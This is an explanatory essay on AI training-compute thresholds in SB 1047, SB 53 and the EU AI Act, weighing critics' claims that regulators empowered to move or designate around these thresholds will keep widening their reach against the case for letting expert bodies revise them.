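# Do regulators with power over AI compute thresholds keep widening their reach? The record of SB 1047, the EU AI Act and later laws

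## Compute thresholds and the power to change them

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set by lawmakers. Developers who use more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model take on legal duties, such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have used these thresholds to identify "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Because the technology changes quickly, some lawmakers also let an official body change the threshold or add individual models to the covered group. Critics feared that a body with these powers would keep using them to expand its own authority.

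The argument began largely over SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have put safety duties on developers of models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train, according to a California Assembly analysis. An early version of the bill (California Legislature, 2024) would also have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, with authority to charge fees. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

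The EU AI Act, also passed in 2024, is a general law on AI. Its heaviest duties on model developers are for those building "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models). The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these developers through its AI Office. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt, which mostly requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents. New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53, according to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation.

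### Counting the arithmetic

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers little by little using data, and each adjustment takes arithmetic. One arithmetic step on numbers in the usual format, floating point, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these steps used in training.

Training compute, measured in FLOP, is the total number of operations used to train a model, which is easily confused with the number of operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at 312 trillion operations a second, which comes to about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At that rate, a single chip would need about a thousand years to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers reach that total in months by running thousands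 of chips at once.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model (the forward pass) costs about two operations for each parameter in use. Working out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) costs about twice as much again, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token, and so:

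C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. N counts only active parameters because some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the unused ones add no compute.

Llama 3.1 405B is a good worked example because Meta published the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

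The formula leaves out some of the computation used to relate each token to the others around it, which grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a detailed count that includes it: 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 6 percent more. The gap is small because only about 5 percent of the training used very long texts. It doesn't change which legal thresholds the model crosses, since both figures are about four times the EU threshold and well under half of the 10²⁶ that California later chose.

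The other method estimates compute from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they actually achieved. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, gives the example of a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. If the chips ran at half their top speed, the total is 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models with enough published information for both and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

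Deciding which compute to count is harder than doing the arithmetic. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the single large run at the start, because the research linking compute to performance is based on that phase and developers repeat the later tuning many times. EU lawmakers also included fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, according to the European Commission's text of Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles.

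Under the guidelines, if a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the computation behind all 100 counts toward the threshold. If a small model learns from a large model's outputs, the computation used to train the large model does not count. The Commission adds that its list of exclusions may change as technology evolves, so a model near the threshold could become subject to the law or exempt from it without any change to the number in the statute.

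### A first filter, and a crude one

Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for danger because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and because regulators can obtain the figure at a useful time. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that a model will cross a threshold. EU lawmakers reasoned similarly in a recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources in advance.

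Counting compute is also fairly inexpensive, and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check the count without seeing the developer's secrets. Because computing costs money, a high threshold leaves out most universities and small firms without anyone having to define a small firm.

Testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack is a better measure of risk than any operation count, and the number of people who use the model may be too. But a model can be tested only after it is trained, and its users can be counted only after it is released. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as an "initial filter". Under their proposal, crossing the threshold would lead to notification and closer examination, and the results would mostly determine which safeguards the developer must adopt.

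Compute is a poor measure of risk, though, because some models above a threshold will be harmless and some below it will be harmful. Better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Small additions after pre-training can also improve a model a great deal. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a school mathematics benchmark rose from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent more compute.

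Models also use compute when they answer questions, which is called inference. Letting a model work longer on each question can improve its answers without adding to its training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that every existing threshold regime is based on training compute and that none imposes a duty tied to inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that laws based on the scale of pre-training could lose their effect as developers turn to methods that use more inference.

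These weaknesses are a reason not to rely on a compute threshold at all, but they are also the best reason to let someone change it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy going wrong, recommends that any threshold in law be able to change over time. The worse the proxy, the more discretion regulators seem to need, and critics of these laws object to that discretion.

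### Who changes an ageing threshold

There are reasons to move a threshold in either direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since developers can now match earlier frontier models with less compute. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it. Experience may show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, and cheaper computing brings in developers with fewer resources to comply. Erben and colleagues add that regulators have limited staff to examine models. A body with the power to revise a threshold could therefore use it to either widen or narrow the law's reach.

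One of lawmakers' three broad options is to write a fixed compute threshold into law, which gives developers certainty for as long as the threshold remains useful.

Lawmakers can instead keep the decision for the legislature and have an agency advise it. California did this in SB 53, which applies to models above 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under AGORA's copy of California SB 53 (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether and how to update the definitions. The Legislature decides whether to make the changes, as it could with a fixed threshold, so the main practical difference is that an agency must review the threshold every year.

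The remaining option is to let an official body revise the threshold. Article 51 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which can change or supplement non-essential parts of an EU law unless Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects. According to Caputo, the 10²⁶ figure in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 was likewise a placeholder, which was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce consulted others and set a replacement. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

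A law that lets officials change a threshold can still limit their choice by giving them a formula. Erben and colleagues describe one that would hold the threshold at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run. Officials would then have less to decide, but the leading laboratories could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose.

Designation is a separate power that lets an official body apply the duties to a particular model, whatever its compute, without changing the general threshold. Article 52 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, based on criteria set out in an annex. The recital's examples of such criteria include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The Commission may also amend the criteria by delegated act.

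A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and a company whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Still, a regulator could extend its reach considerably through designation without changing the threshold, so anyone checking for mission creep has to consider both powers.

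### What would count as mission creep

"Mission creep" here means growth in a body's coverage or remit beyond what the legislature set out when it created the power. People also use the term loosely for almost any growth in government, but a testable definition needs a starting point.

A law's coverage, meaning the models or developers its duties reach, and its oversight body's remit, meaning the tasks and powers that body holds, can each grow without the other. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for certain AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. This enlarged the Office's remit but did not change the threshold for systemic-risk models. Because legislators made the change, it is weak evidence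 that regulators extend their own powers.

Coverage can widen in two ways. The first is by decision, when an official body lowers a threshold, adds a criterion or designates a model. For example, the Commission could designate a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP because tens of millions of people used it.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow, even if no official changes it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts the static EU threshold with frontier training compute, which doubles about every six months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model. That ratio puts the Llama 2 model at roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU threshold, while Meta's flagship one generation later was far above it.

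Only widening by decision bears directly on the critics' prediction, and a single instance would not show that a body *keeps* widening its reach. That would require a series of decisions to widen it, and any decision to raise a threshold or release a model from the rules would count against the prediction.

Some decisions will also be hard to classify, because the legislature asked for revisions. Recital 111 calls the EU figure an "initial threshold" and provides for its adjustment. It also defines the target as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the target moves with the frontier. If the Commission lowered the threshold because frontier developers had begun to need less compute, its decision would widen coverage but still serve the Act's purpose. Lowering the threshold to keep covering models as capable as those of 2024, long after the frontier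 had moved past them, would be much harder to reconcile with that purpose, and the charge of mission creep would have some merit.

Inaction is also hard to classify. If a regulator could raise an outdated threshold but doesn't, it has made no formal decision, so the resulting growth in the threshold's reach counts as widening by default. A critic can fairly reply that leaving the threshold alone is also a choice when the regulator has a duty to keep it current.

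## The case that such bodies will keep widening their coverage

The prediction developed in California in the spring and summer of 2024, when SB 1047 still provided for a Frontier Model Division. Dean Ball, then a fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued for it most forcefully. After the State Senate passed the bill on May 21, he warned in *California Senate Passes SB 1047*, an issue of his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the Division could change the threshold for covered models (those subject to the bill's duties), "conceivably widening its jurisdiction over time".

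The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also objected to the bill. Its *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation* complained that the Division would "define its own scope". Its *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* quoted R Street fellow Adam Thierer, who wrote of "sweeping powers to regulate advanced AI systems". The Heritage Foundation's commentary *California’s Gift to Big Tech* (June 2024) called the Division a "new bureaucratic Leviathan". The trade group Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, but its *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* focused on vague duties and the threat of perjury charges.

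The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made the most direct forecast. In a letter to Senator Wiener on August 2, a16z (2024) warned of a significant risk that the Division would regulate more and more startups. It complained that the Division would have "unchecked discretion" over the thresholds, with "no guarantee that it will constrain its own authority to regulate startups".

Anthropic (2024), which accepted the bill's aims and later gave it measured support, had a similar worry. In a July 23 letter, it described the new agencies' mandate as "broad yet vague" and warned that the Division, depending on its opinions or political agenda, might end up harming start-ups and independent developers. It asked legislators to abolish the Division and let an existing agency raise the threshold but not lower it.

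The Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, objected that EU lawmakers had given the Commission significant power to change which models count as posing systemic risk, leaving companies with little certainty.

Most of these statements are about what a body *could* do. Ball also tried to explain why it would.

### The regulator with too little to do

In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, also from mid-2024, Ball assumes that over ten or twenty years AI will threaten the livelihoods of politically powerful groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators will feel pressure from those groups. He then imagines working at the Division. The FBI would take over much of the work if someone used AI to attack a water plant, and otherwise the staff would have little to do but file developers' safety certificates. Yet a new agency needs to prove its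 value.

Ball describes regulatory expansion as gradual, writing that "regulation does not spin out of control on day one". Suppose that parents start teaching their children at home with AI and public schools lose pupils. Teachers' unions want someone to investigate. The Division has no authority over education, but it has expertise on the models, and its budget may depend on legislators whom the unions can influence. So its staff reread the certificates, find one inadequate, and demand records or encourage a lawsuit. In the next session, grateful legislators give the Division more staff and wider authority.

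The story is believable, but most of the growth in it is in the regulator's remit rather than its coverage, and the legislature grants the biggest new power. Ball's point about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, comes closer to a case of a regulator widening coverage by its own decision. In the draft he was reading, the $100 million cost minimum didn't apply to a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, and the Division could change the compute figure for those models "at will". He saw nothing to stop the Division from choosing a figure low enough to cover virtually any model relevant to education or legal services.

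The argument relies on claims about budgets, blame, public attention and vague law, some of which hold up better than others.

### Budgets and staff

The economist William Niskanen gave the classic account of budget-seeking officials in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). He reasoned that officials can't keep a profit, but their pay, rank and influence tend to rise with their agency's budget, so they try to make the budget as large as possible. They have an advantage because they know what the work costs and the legislature doesn't. They can offer the legislature a year's work for a year's budget, with no option to buy less.

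A simple version of his model shows how much difference this could make. Let Q be the amount of work, say the number of models the agency supervises. Suppose the work is worth aQ − bQ² to the legislature and costs cQ + dQ², where a, b, c and d are positive and a is larger than c. The legislature does best where value exceeds cost by the most:

Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)

The agency prefers to expand until value only just covers cost, since the legislature would refuse anything beyond that:

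Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

That is twice as much work, provided the last of it still has some value to the legislature. An agency that can revise its own threshold could go further, because it could increase its workload without asking the legislature. Fees strengthen the incentive to expand. Ball expected the Division to begin with dozens of staff, funded by fees and fines on AI developers.

But the bill weakened the link between the Division's coverage and its budget. The California Legislature's *Bill Text* put the fees into a fund that the Division could spend only after the Legislature appropriated the money. Covering more developers would have raised more in fees without automatically giving the Division more to spend. Some incentive to widen coverage remained, because the Division's director could have cited the fees when asking for a larger appropriation.

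Political scientists have also questioned whether officials want large budgets at all. Patrick Dunleavy, in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), argued that senior officials gain little from money that only passes through their agency, and would rather run a small, prestigious unit with interesting work. Such an official would rather deal with five frontier laboratories than handle the paperwork of two hundred start-ups. James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), argued that agencies often value autonomy above size and turn down tasks that could bring trouble, as when J. Edgar Hoover long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement. Niskanen himself later accepted that officials care most about the discretionary part of a budget, which is the money left after paying for the required work. Having to cover more models without more staff would reduce that discretionary part.

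Another objection is that industry may capture the regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries commonly obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A reader of Hyperdimensional made a related objection to Ball, saying that slippery slopes "can often slip both ways" because technology companies have political influence, as teachers' unions do, and can also threaten to leave California. Ball replied that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill applied to anyone distributing a model in the state. His reply doesn't address lobbying and campaign donations. But capture wouldn't necessarily narrow coverage. The Heritage Foundation's main complaint was that large companies would use the rules to hold back smaller rivals, and a large company with that aim might welcome a lower threshold.

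On balance, the budget argument gives a better reason to expect a growing staff than a falling threshold.

### Blame for the harm that officials missed

An official who leaves a dangerous model outside the rules may have to explain the decision to a legislative committee, but hardly anyone notices when a harmless model is covered and its developer has to pay lawyers and delay a release. Critics of the Food and Drug Administration have argued for decades that this asymmetry makes it too slow to approve drugs. It may also be the best reason to expect threshold decisions to mostly widen coverage.

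Pressure to widen coverage would be greatest just after an incident. If a model trained with less compute than the threshold had helped someone attack a hospital network, few officials would want to defend that threshold. Lowering it might be the right decision, so a critic would need to show that officials lowered it further than the incident justified, or never raised it again when the danger passed.

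But officials also take on blame when they cover a model. Any later harm from it is partly their failure, which gives a cautious official a reason to leave doubtful cases alone. The companies bearing the burden also object publicly. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among SB 1047's opponents, along with industry associations. a16z, with more than $35 billion in committed capital, spoke for start-ups. The blame argument is more convincing for academics and volunteer developers, who have no such advocate.

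### Little attention and vague criteria

Changing 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in a regulation cuts the threshold by 90%, though it looks like a minor edit. Critics reasonably doubt that many people would notice. After the veto, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that only one of the bill's major provisions, liability, had received significant public debate. An annual revision of a technical definition would presumably get less debate.

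The thresholds did get attention, however, and were the first of the bill's provisions that a16z attacked in its letter. But people lacked an accurate idea of them. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, mentions an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident that the $100 million minimum could not be lowered. In fact, the state would have needed a new law to lower it.

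Coverage can also widen because nobody updates a threshold. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog, gave the example of the $10,000 threshold in American financial surveillance, which dates from 1970 and would be around $80,000 if it had kept up with inflation, so it covers more transactions every year. R Street warned that the Division would define its own scope, but also expected it to adjust the AI threshold too slowly as computing power became cheaper. Both could happen if officials are quick to include models and slow to release them, but in the second case coverage would widen without anyone deciding to widen it.

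Vague criteria let an official include a borderline model without changing any numerical threshold. SB 1047's early drafts covered models that performed about as well as a 10²⁶-FLOP model on "relevant benchmarks", without saying which benchmarks, and legislators later removed that test. The EU AI Act's central concept is also vague. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category". The trade association CCIA Europe calls such risks "largely undefined", but it also wants the AI Office to update the threshold on tangible evidence, so it objects only to how officials would use their power.

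*Inside the EU's headache to designate AI models 'with systemic risk'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by February 2025 EU officials were already looking for other ways to designate models, because new training techniques and more efficient use of compute had made the main method less reliable. A regulator might do this either to expand its reach or to replace a measure that no longer worked well, so the search alone is weak evidence of mission creep.

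In *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape* (2024), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute warned that "an aggressive, well-intentioned agency can push the bounds of its authority". He cited the Federal Communications Commission's two decades of litigation over its powers and the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco under its authority over drugs and medical devices. The Supreme Court ruled against the FDA in 2000, but Congress gave it authority over tobacco in 2009. Courts can stop an agency from stretching a vague law, but the attempt may still help to put the question before legislators. That is close to the path Ball described, in which the legislature makes the final decision.

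Legislators replaced the Division in August 2024 with a nine-member board and gave an existing agency the job of updating the compute figures. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the Division "still exists in all but name", because the board's safety guidelines would probably become rules in practice. In another letter that month, Anthropic (2024) also said that the agency's role left some of its concerns unresolved. Mowshowitz granted that regulators sometimes look for things to regulate, but considered the argument moot once the Division was gone. Ball has the stronger argument on guidance, since companies often follow official advice that they could legally ignore. But guidance affects how developers meet their duties and doesn't bring new developers under the law.

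### Would start-ups and open models have been next?

Some forecasts held that SB 1047's coverage could widen without any action by a regulator. Jess Miers, a law professor, suggested in Techdirt's *SB 1047* that better hardware could bring smaller commercial developers over the threshold within five to ten years. *Block SB 1047*, a post in From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, predicted that the bill would apply to a wide range of models in roughly four years.

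Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024) that computing costs would fall, that models using far less compute would match a 10²⁶-FLOP model, and that the threshold would therefore "quickly expand" to cover many more models. Midha conflated two trends that have opposite effects. Cheaper computing helps small companies reach a fixed threshold, but more efficient training lets them build a capable model without reaching it, so they stay outside the law unless someone lowers the threshold or covers models by performance.

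The bill covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations. All three examples in a16z's August letter (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B) fell short of that, and Rinehart estimated the largest, Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵. The letter counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵, compared with none 16 months earlier, but that was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The letter was more convincing about the trend, because at the growth rate it cited, 4.1 times a year, the largest training runs would go from 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about six months.

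The $100 million minimum training cost, which applied alongside the compute test, weakens the prediction that officials would lower the compute threshold. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security that the price of a 10²⁶-operation run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. If the price fell by the same percentage each year, it would be about $59 million in 2027, when the state could first have changed the threshold. At that price, $100 million buys about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, so every newly trained model expensive enough to be covered would already have passed 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold would therefore have covered no more of them, while raising it to 3 × 10²⁶ would have exempted some. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety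 bill* (2024) adds that the board could have raised the thresholds if they had become a problem for small developers.

The critics had a better case on fine-tuning. When a16z wrote its letter, the bill still had no cost minimum for fine-tuned models. At the projected 2024 price, 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have cost about $46 million, more than most start-ups could spend, but the Division could have lowered that compute threshold. This mattered especially for open models, which anyone can download and modify. The August amendments closed the gap by covering fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning compute cost at least $10 million. Critics continued to argue that liability would discourage companies from releasing open models. That argument concerns the burden on covered developers and could be true even if coverage never grew.

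One drawback of setting a minimum cost is that someone has to check whether companies meet it. The R Street Institute's 2024 *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* predicted that the Division would have an incentive to investigate companies' finances to make sure they were not training covered models. Developers outside the law could therefore have faced questions from its regulator anyway.

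The EU AI Act has no cost minimum for systemic-risk models, so the Commission's record is a more direct test of the prediction.

### The objection to unelected lawmakers

Some critics would object to a movable threshold even if officials never moved it. *Block SB 1047* criticizes giving "unelected bureaucrats" broad powers to change regulatory standards. The underlying argument is that a threshold determines who has legal duties and who can be penalized, so changing it amounts to making law, and voters should be able to remove the people who make law. An agency's record of restraint doesn't answer this objection, because the agency still has the power.

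Defenders of delegation can reply that the legislature chose to grant the power, can limit it and can take it back, and that courts can overrule an agency that exceeds it. The strength of this reply depends on the limits. Anthropic's proposal to let officials only raise the threshold would have stopped them from widening coverage by changing it, but unelected officials would still have decided which companies to release from the rules.

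Few opponents of SB 1047 rejected delegation altogether. In *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, written the day after the veto, the R Street Institute condemned the plan for a "general-purpose regulatory bureaucracy" but preferred to rely on bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which already have broad powers within their own fields. It objected to an agency whose subject, AI models, might eventually touch every industry. That is a serious argument about the agency's scope, and it would apply equally if the legislature had fixed the threshold permanently.

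The charge can also persist after the facts that prompted it have changed. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and it leaves changes to its definitions to the Legislature. But in 2025, R Street Institute's *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor* described it as giving state agencies broad authority to decide on their own whether new AI products are safe.

### Evidence that would settle the prediction

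Just as one lowered threshold wouldn't confirm the prediction, one quiet year wouldn't refute it. These observations would make it more likely to be true:

- Officials lower a compute threshold, or add a criterion, without evidence that dangerous abilities now take less compute, and later do so again.
- They designate models from small companies or open-source groups that are well behind the frontier.
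- They have a duty to keep a threshold current but leave it alone for years while it covers more and more ordinary models. This is weaker evidence, since neglect would look the same.
- An agency's requests for money or staff cite the number of models it has chosen to cover.

These would count against it:

- Officials raise a threshold, or release a model after its developer asks them to reconsider.
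- A model below the threshold causes a public scare, and officials with the power to designate it decline to.
- Officials hold the power for several years, with the staff to use it, and make no decision that widens coverage.

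## The case for letting an expert body move the line

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Training compute for notable models had been growing four- to five-fold a year, according to Erben and colleagues, which comes to at least tenfold over those twenty months. A threshold set to cover only frontier models on the day of the agreement could therefore have been ten times too low before any developer had to comply with it.

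The defenders' case rests mainly on this difference in speed. A legislature could keep amending the number, but it would have to return to a technical definition every year or two. An outdated threshold burdens developers it covers by mistake, and it can also overload the regulator. If a regulator has enough staff to examine twenty models closely and the law gives it two hundred, it will probably neglect some of the twenty that matter. Specialists with the power to revise the figure could correct an error in either direction within months, so legislators could start with a rough guess.

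Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. One surprise was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developer spent about 20 percent of its compute on post-training, the tuning that follows the main run. For Llama 3.1 405B, they estimate that one tuning stage used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. If specialists couldn't foresee that shift a year ahead, legislators writing a law to last a decade had little chance. Their admission is also a reason to doubt the specialists, but a specialist body can at least change its mind quickly.

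### Which way the threshold should move

Supporters of a movable threshold don't all want to move it in the same direction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on building a "pause button" for AI, warns that new architectures and training techniques would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. It proposes letting regulators revise thresholds quickly, citing the EU's delegated acts as an example. The worry about outdated thresholds suggests lowering them, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10²⁶ threshold as meant to rise so that it affects only a few frontier systems.

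The right threshold depends on what it is supposed to track. It could track a fixed level of ability, such as the point at which a model becomes useful for planning a cyberattack. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for that ability every year. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then have to fall to 2.5 × 10²⁴ in two years. If the threshold instead tracked the frontier, and the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, it would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ over the same period, which is 64 times as high.

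Erben and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers but favor a threshold that moves with the frontier. They argue that tracking a fixed level of ability becomes harder as training grows more efficient, and that measuring this efficiency at frontier scale is prohibitively expensive. They also expect society to adapt, since defenders will have better models too. The EU AI Act supports their position, because its target also moves with the frontier.

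On this view, raising the threshold is the normal correction. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safe just because newer models are better at it. Unless society has adapted to that risk, something other than the compute threshold has to address it.

### A threshold for ten to twenty models

The study by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla is one of six that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, announced in October 2025. Outside experts prepared the studies in close collaboration with the AI Office to inform how the Commission applies the Act. According to a notice in the study, its content doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

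Erben and colleagues advise using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They argue that a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They were unsure how many it would cover, and their projections for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 models to 2,007. Even the lowest projection is above the 10 to 20 models they want to identify.

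Under one proposal, the regulator would review the threshold twice a year with technical experts. They would consider how many models it covers, how much more capable recent models have become, and whether developers now need less compute for the same results. Because the threshold has to hold until the next review, the regulator would base it on the compute levels expected by then. With compute growing four- to five-fold a year, it would need to allow for roughly a doubling between reviews.

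The regulator should also raise the threshold if evaluations keep finding little risk in the covered models. It could publish a non-binding forecast of future thresholds to avoid surprising developers in the middle of a training run, which typically lasts two to six months.

Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, after using other parts of the law, especially designation. Abilities that first appear in the largest models later become available with less compute, but a regulator that lowered the threshold to keep up would bring in many old models along with the few new ones it wanted.

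They do say that new frontier models could fall below the threshold if training became more efficient faster than training runs grew. The regulator might then have to lower the threshold and add a cutoff date to keep older models out. A worse possibility is that developers stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones through post-training, using little compute. Compute would then no longer indicate which models were most capable, and lowering the threshold would cover a great many models without reliably catching the dangerous ones. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

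The high threshold and the power to designate depend on each other. *Beyond Training* cites research identifying four ways to build a frontier-level model without crossing a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using much more compute to answer each question. A regulator that could designate such models individually would have less reason to keep the general threshold low. Abolishing designation, as some critics want, would weaken the case for setting the threshold as high as 10²⁶ operations.

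### Three designs and their weaknesses

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the AI Act has no automatic formula for keeping the threshold current. Erben and colleagues compare three ways to organize the updates.

Erben and colleagues call the formula tied to the largest known training run a dynamic threshold. Critics should like that this threshold can only rise unless someone corrects an estimate, since the largest run to date can be overtaken but can't shrink. But the formula couldn't respond if dangerous abilities began to take less compute, which Erben and colleagues consider its most serious weakness. Developers would also find it hard to plan around a figure that depended on what their competitors trained and chose to disclose.

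Under periodic review, the regulator would reconsider the threshold once or twice a year after consulting industry and technical experts. Developers would know when a change might come, and the regulator would have time to examine the evidence. But developers could schedule projects around the review or choose what to disclose before it, and a breakthrough just after a review might go unaddressed for months.

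In the last design, a scientific panel or specialized office would carry out ongoing assessments and could propose or make changes to the threshold whenever the evidence justified them. This body would need substantial staff, as well as rules to keep it transparent and accountable. Developers might suddenly find that a model they had thought exempt needed an assessment, and they could still try to influence the threshold by disclosing information selectively.

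Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer ongoing assessment. They argue that a permanent staff would build expertise that an occasional committee lacks and could respond quickly when training methods change. Their summary combines ongoing assessment with the twice-yearly reviews, so the office would monitor developments continuously and call an extra review when necessary.

This design also leaves officials the most discretion, so critics have the most reason to fear it. The study mentions a possible safeguard, a minimum period between changes, but says little about who would check the office's judgment. A formula with an exception for emergencies would give officials much less discretion. Letting an office move the line is reasonable if the main danger is a sudden technical change, but less so if the main danger is an agency with an interest in expanding.

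### The companies' request for 10²⁶

Some of the pressure to use the EU's power came from companies that wanted fewer models covered. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks for faster work on a delegated act raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, with the change preferably in place before the duties began on August 2, 2025. It argues that the 10²⁵ threshold covers less capable models than the law was originally meant to cover.

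The submission also objects to counting the compute used to modify a model together with the compute used to train the original. A small company that made minor changes to a model just under 10²⁵ could push the total over the threshold and take on the duties of a systemic-risk provider. The company might skip a small safety improvement to avoid this. The submission proposes letting companies rely on capability tests instead of compute, and leaving the compute used to generate artificial training data out of the total.

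Each of these changes would narrow coverage or give companies another way out of it. The companies may not have wanted the Commission to have so much power, since a firm can ask an official for a favorable decision while wishing the official had no say. But if the number had been fixed in the Act, they would have needed Parliament and the Council to amend it. Predictions based only on a regulator's incentives leave out this pressure from companies, and here the companies and the Commission's outside experts wanted the same figure.

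### When popularity is the risk

Defenders of a movable threshold can also argue for deliberately widening coverage. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre studies, considers models that are dangerous because so many people use them. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, which includes someone who types questions into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote.

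Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A model that slightly favors one side of a political question has little effect on any one user, but it could shift public opinion if millions of people consult it. Any reasonably capable model could do this, even one far from the frontier. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but argue that its harms are almost certainly happening already, though they are less severe than those feared from frontier models.

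To measure reach, companies offering a model through an app or a programming interface would report each month how many people had used it more than a set number of times, and the regulator would add up the figures for each model. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts because they don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because most people don't know which version they are using. They suggest that reach might become relevant at millions of users. A model could drop back below that level as people moved to newer ones.

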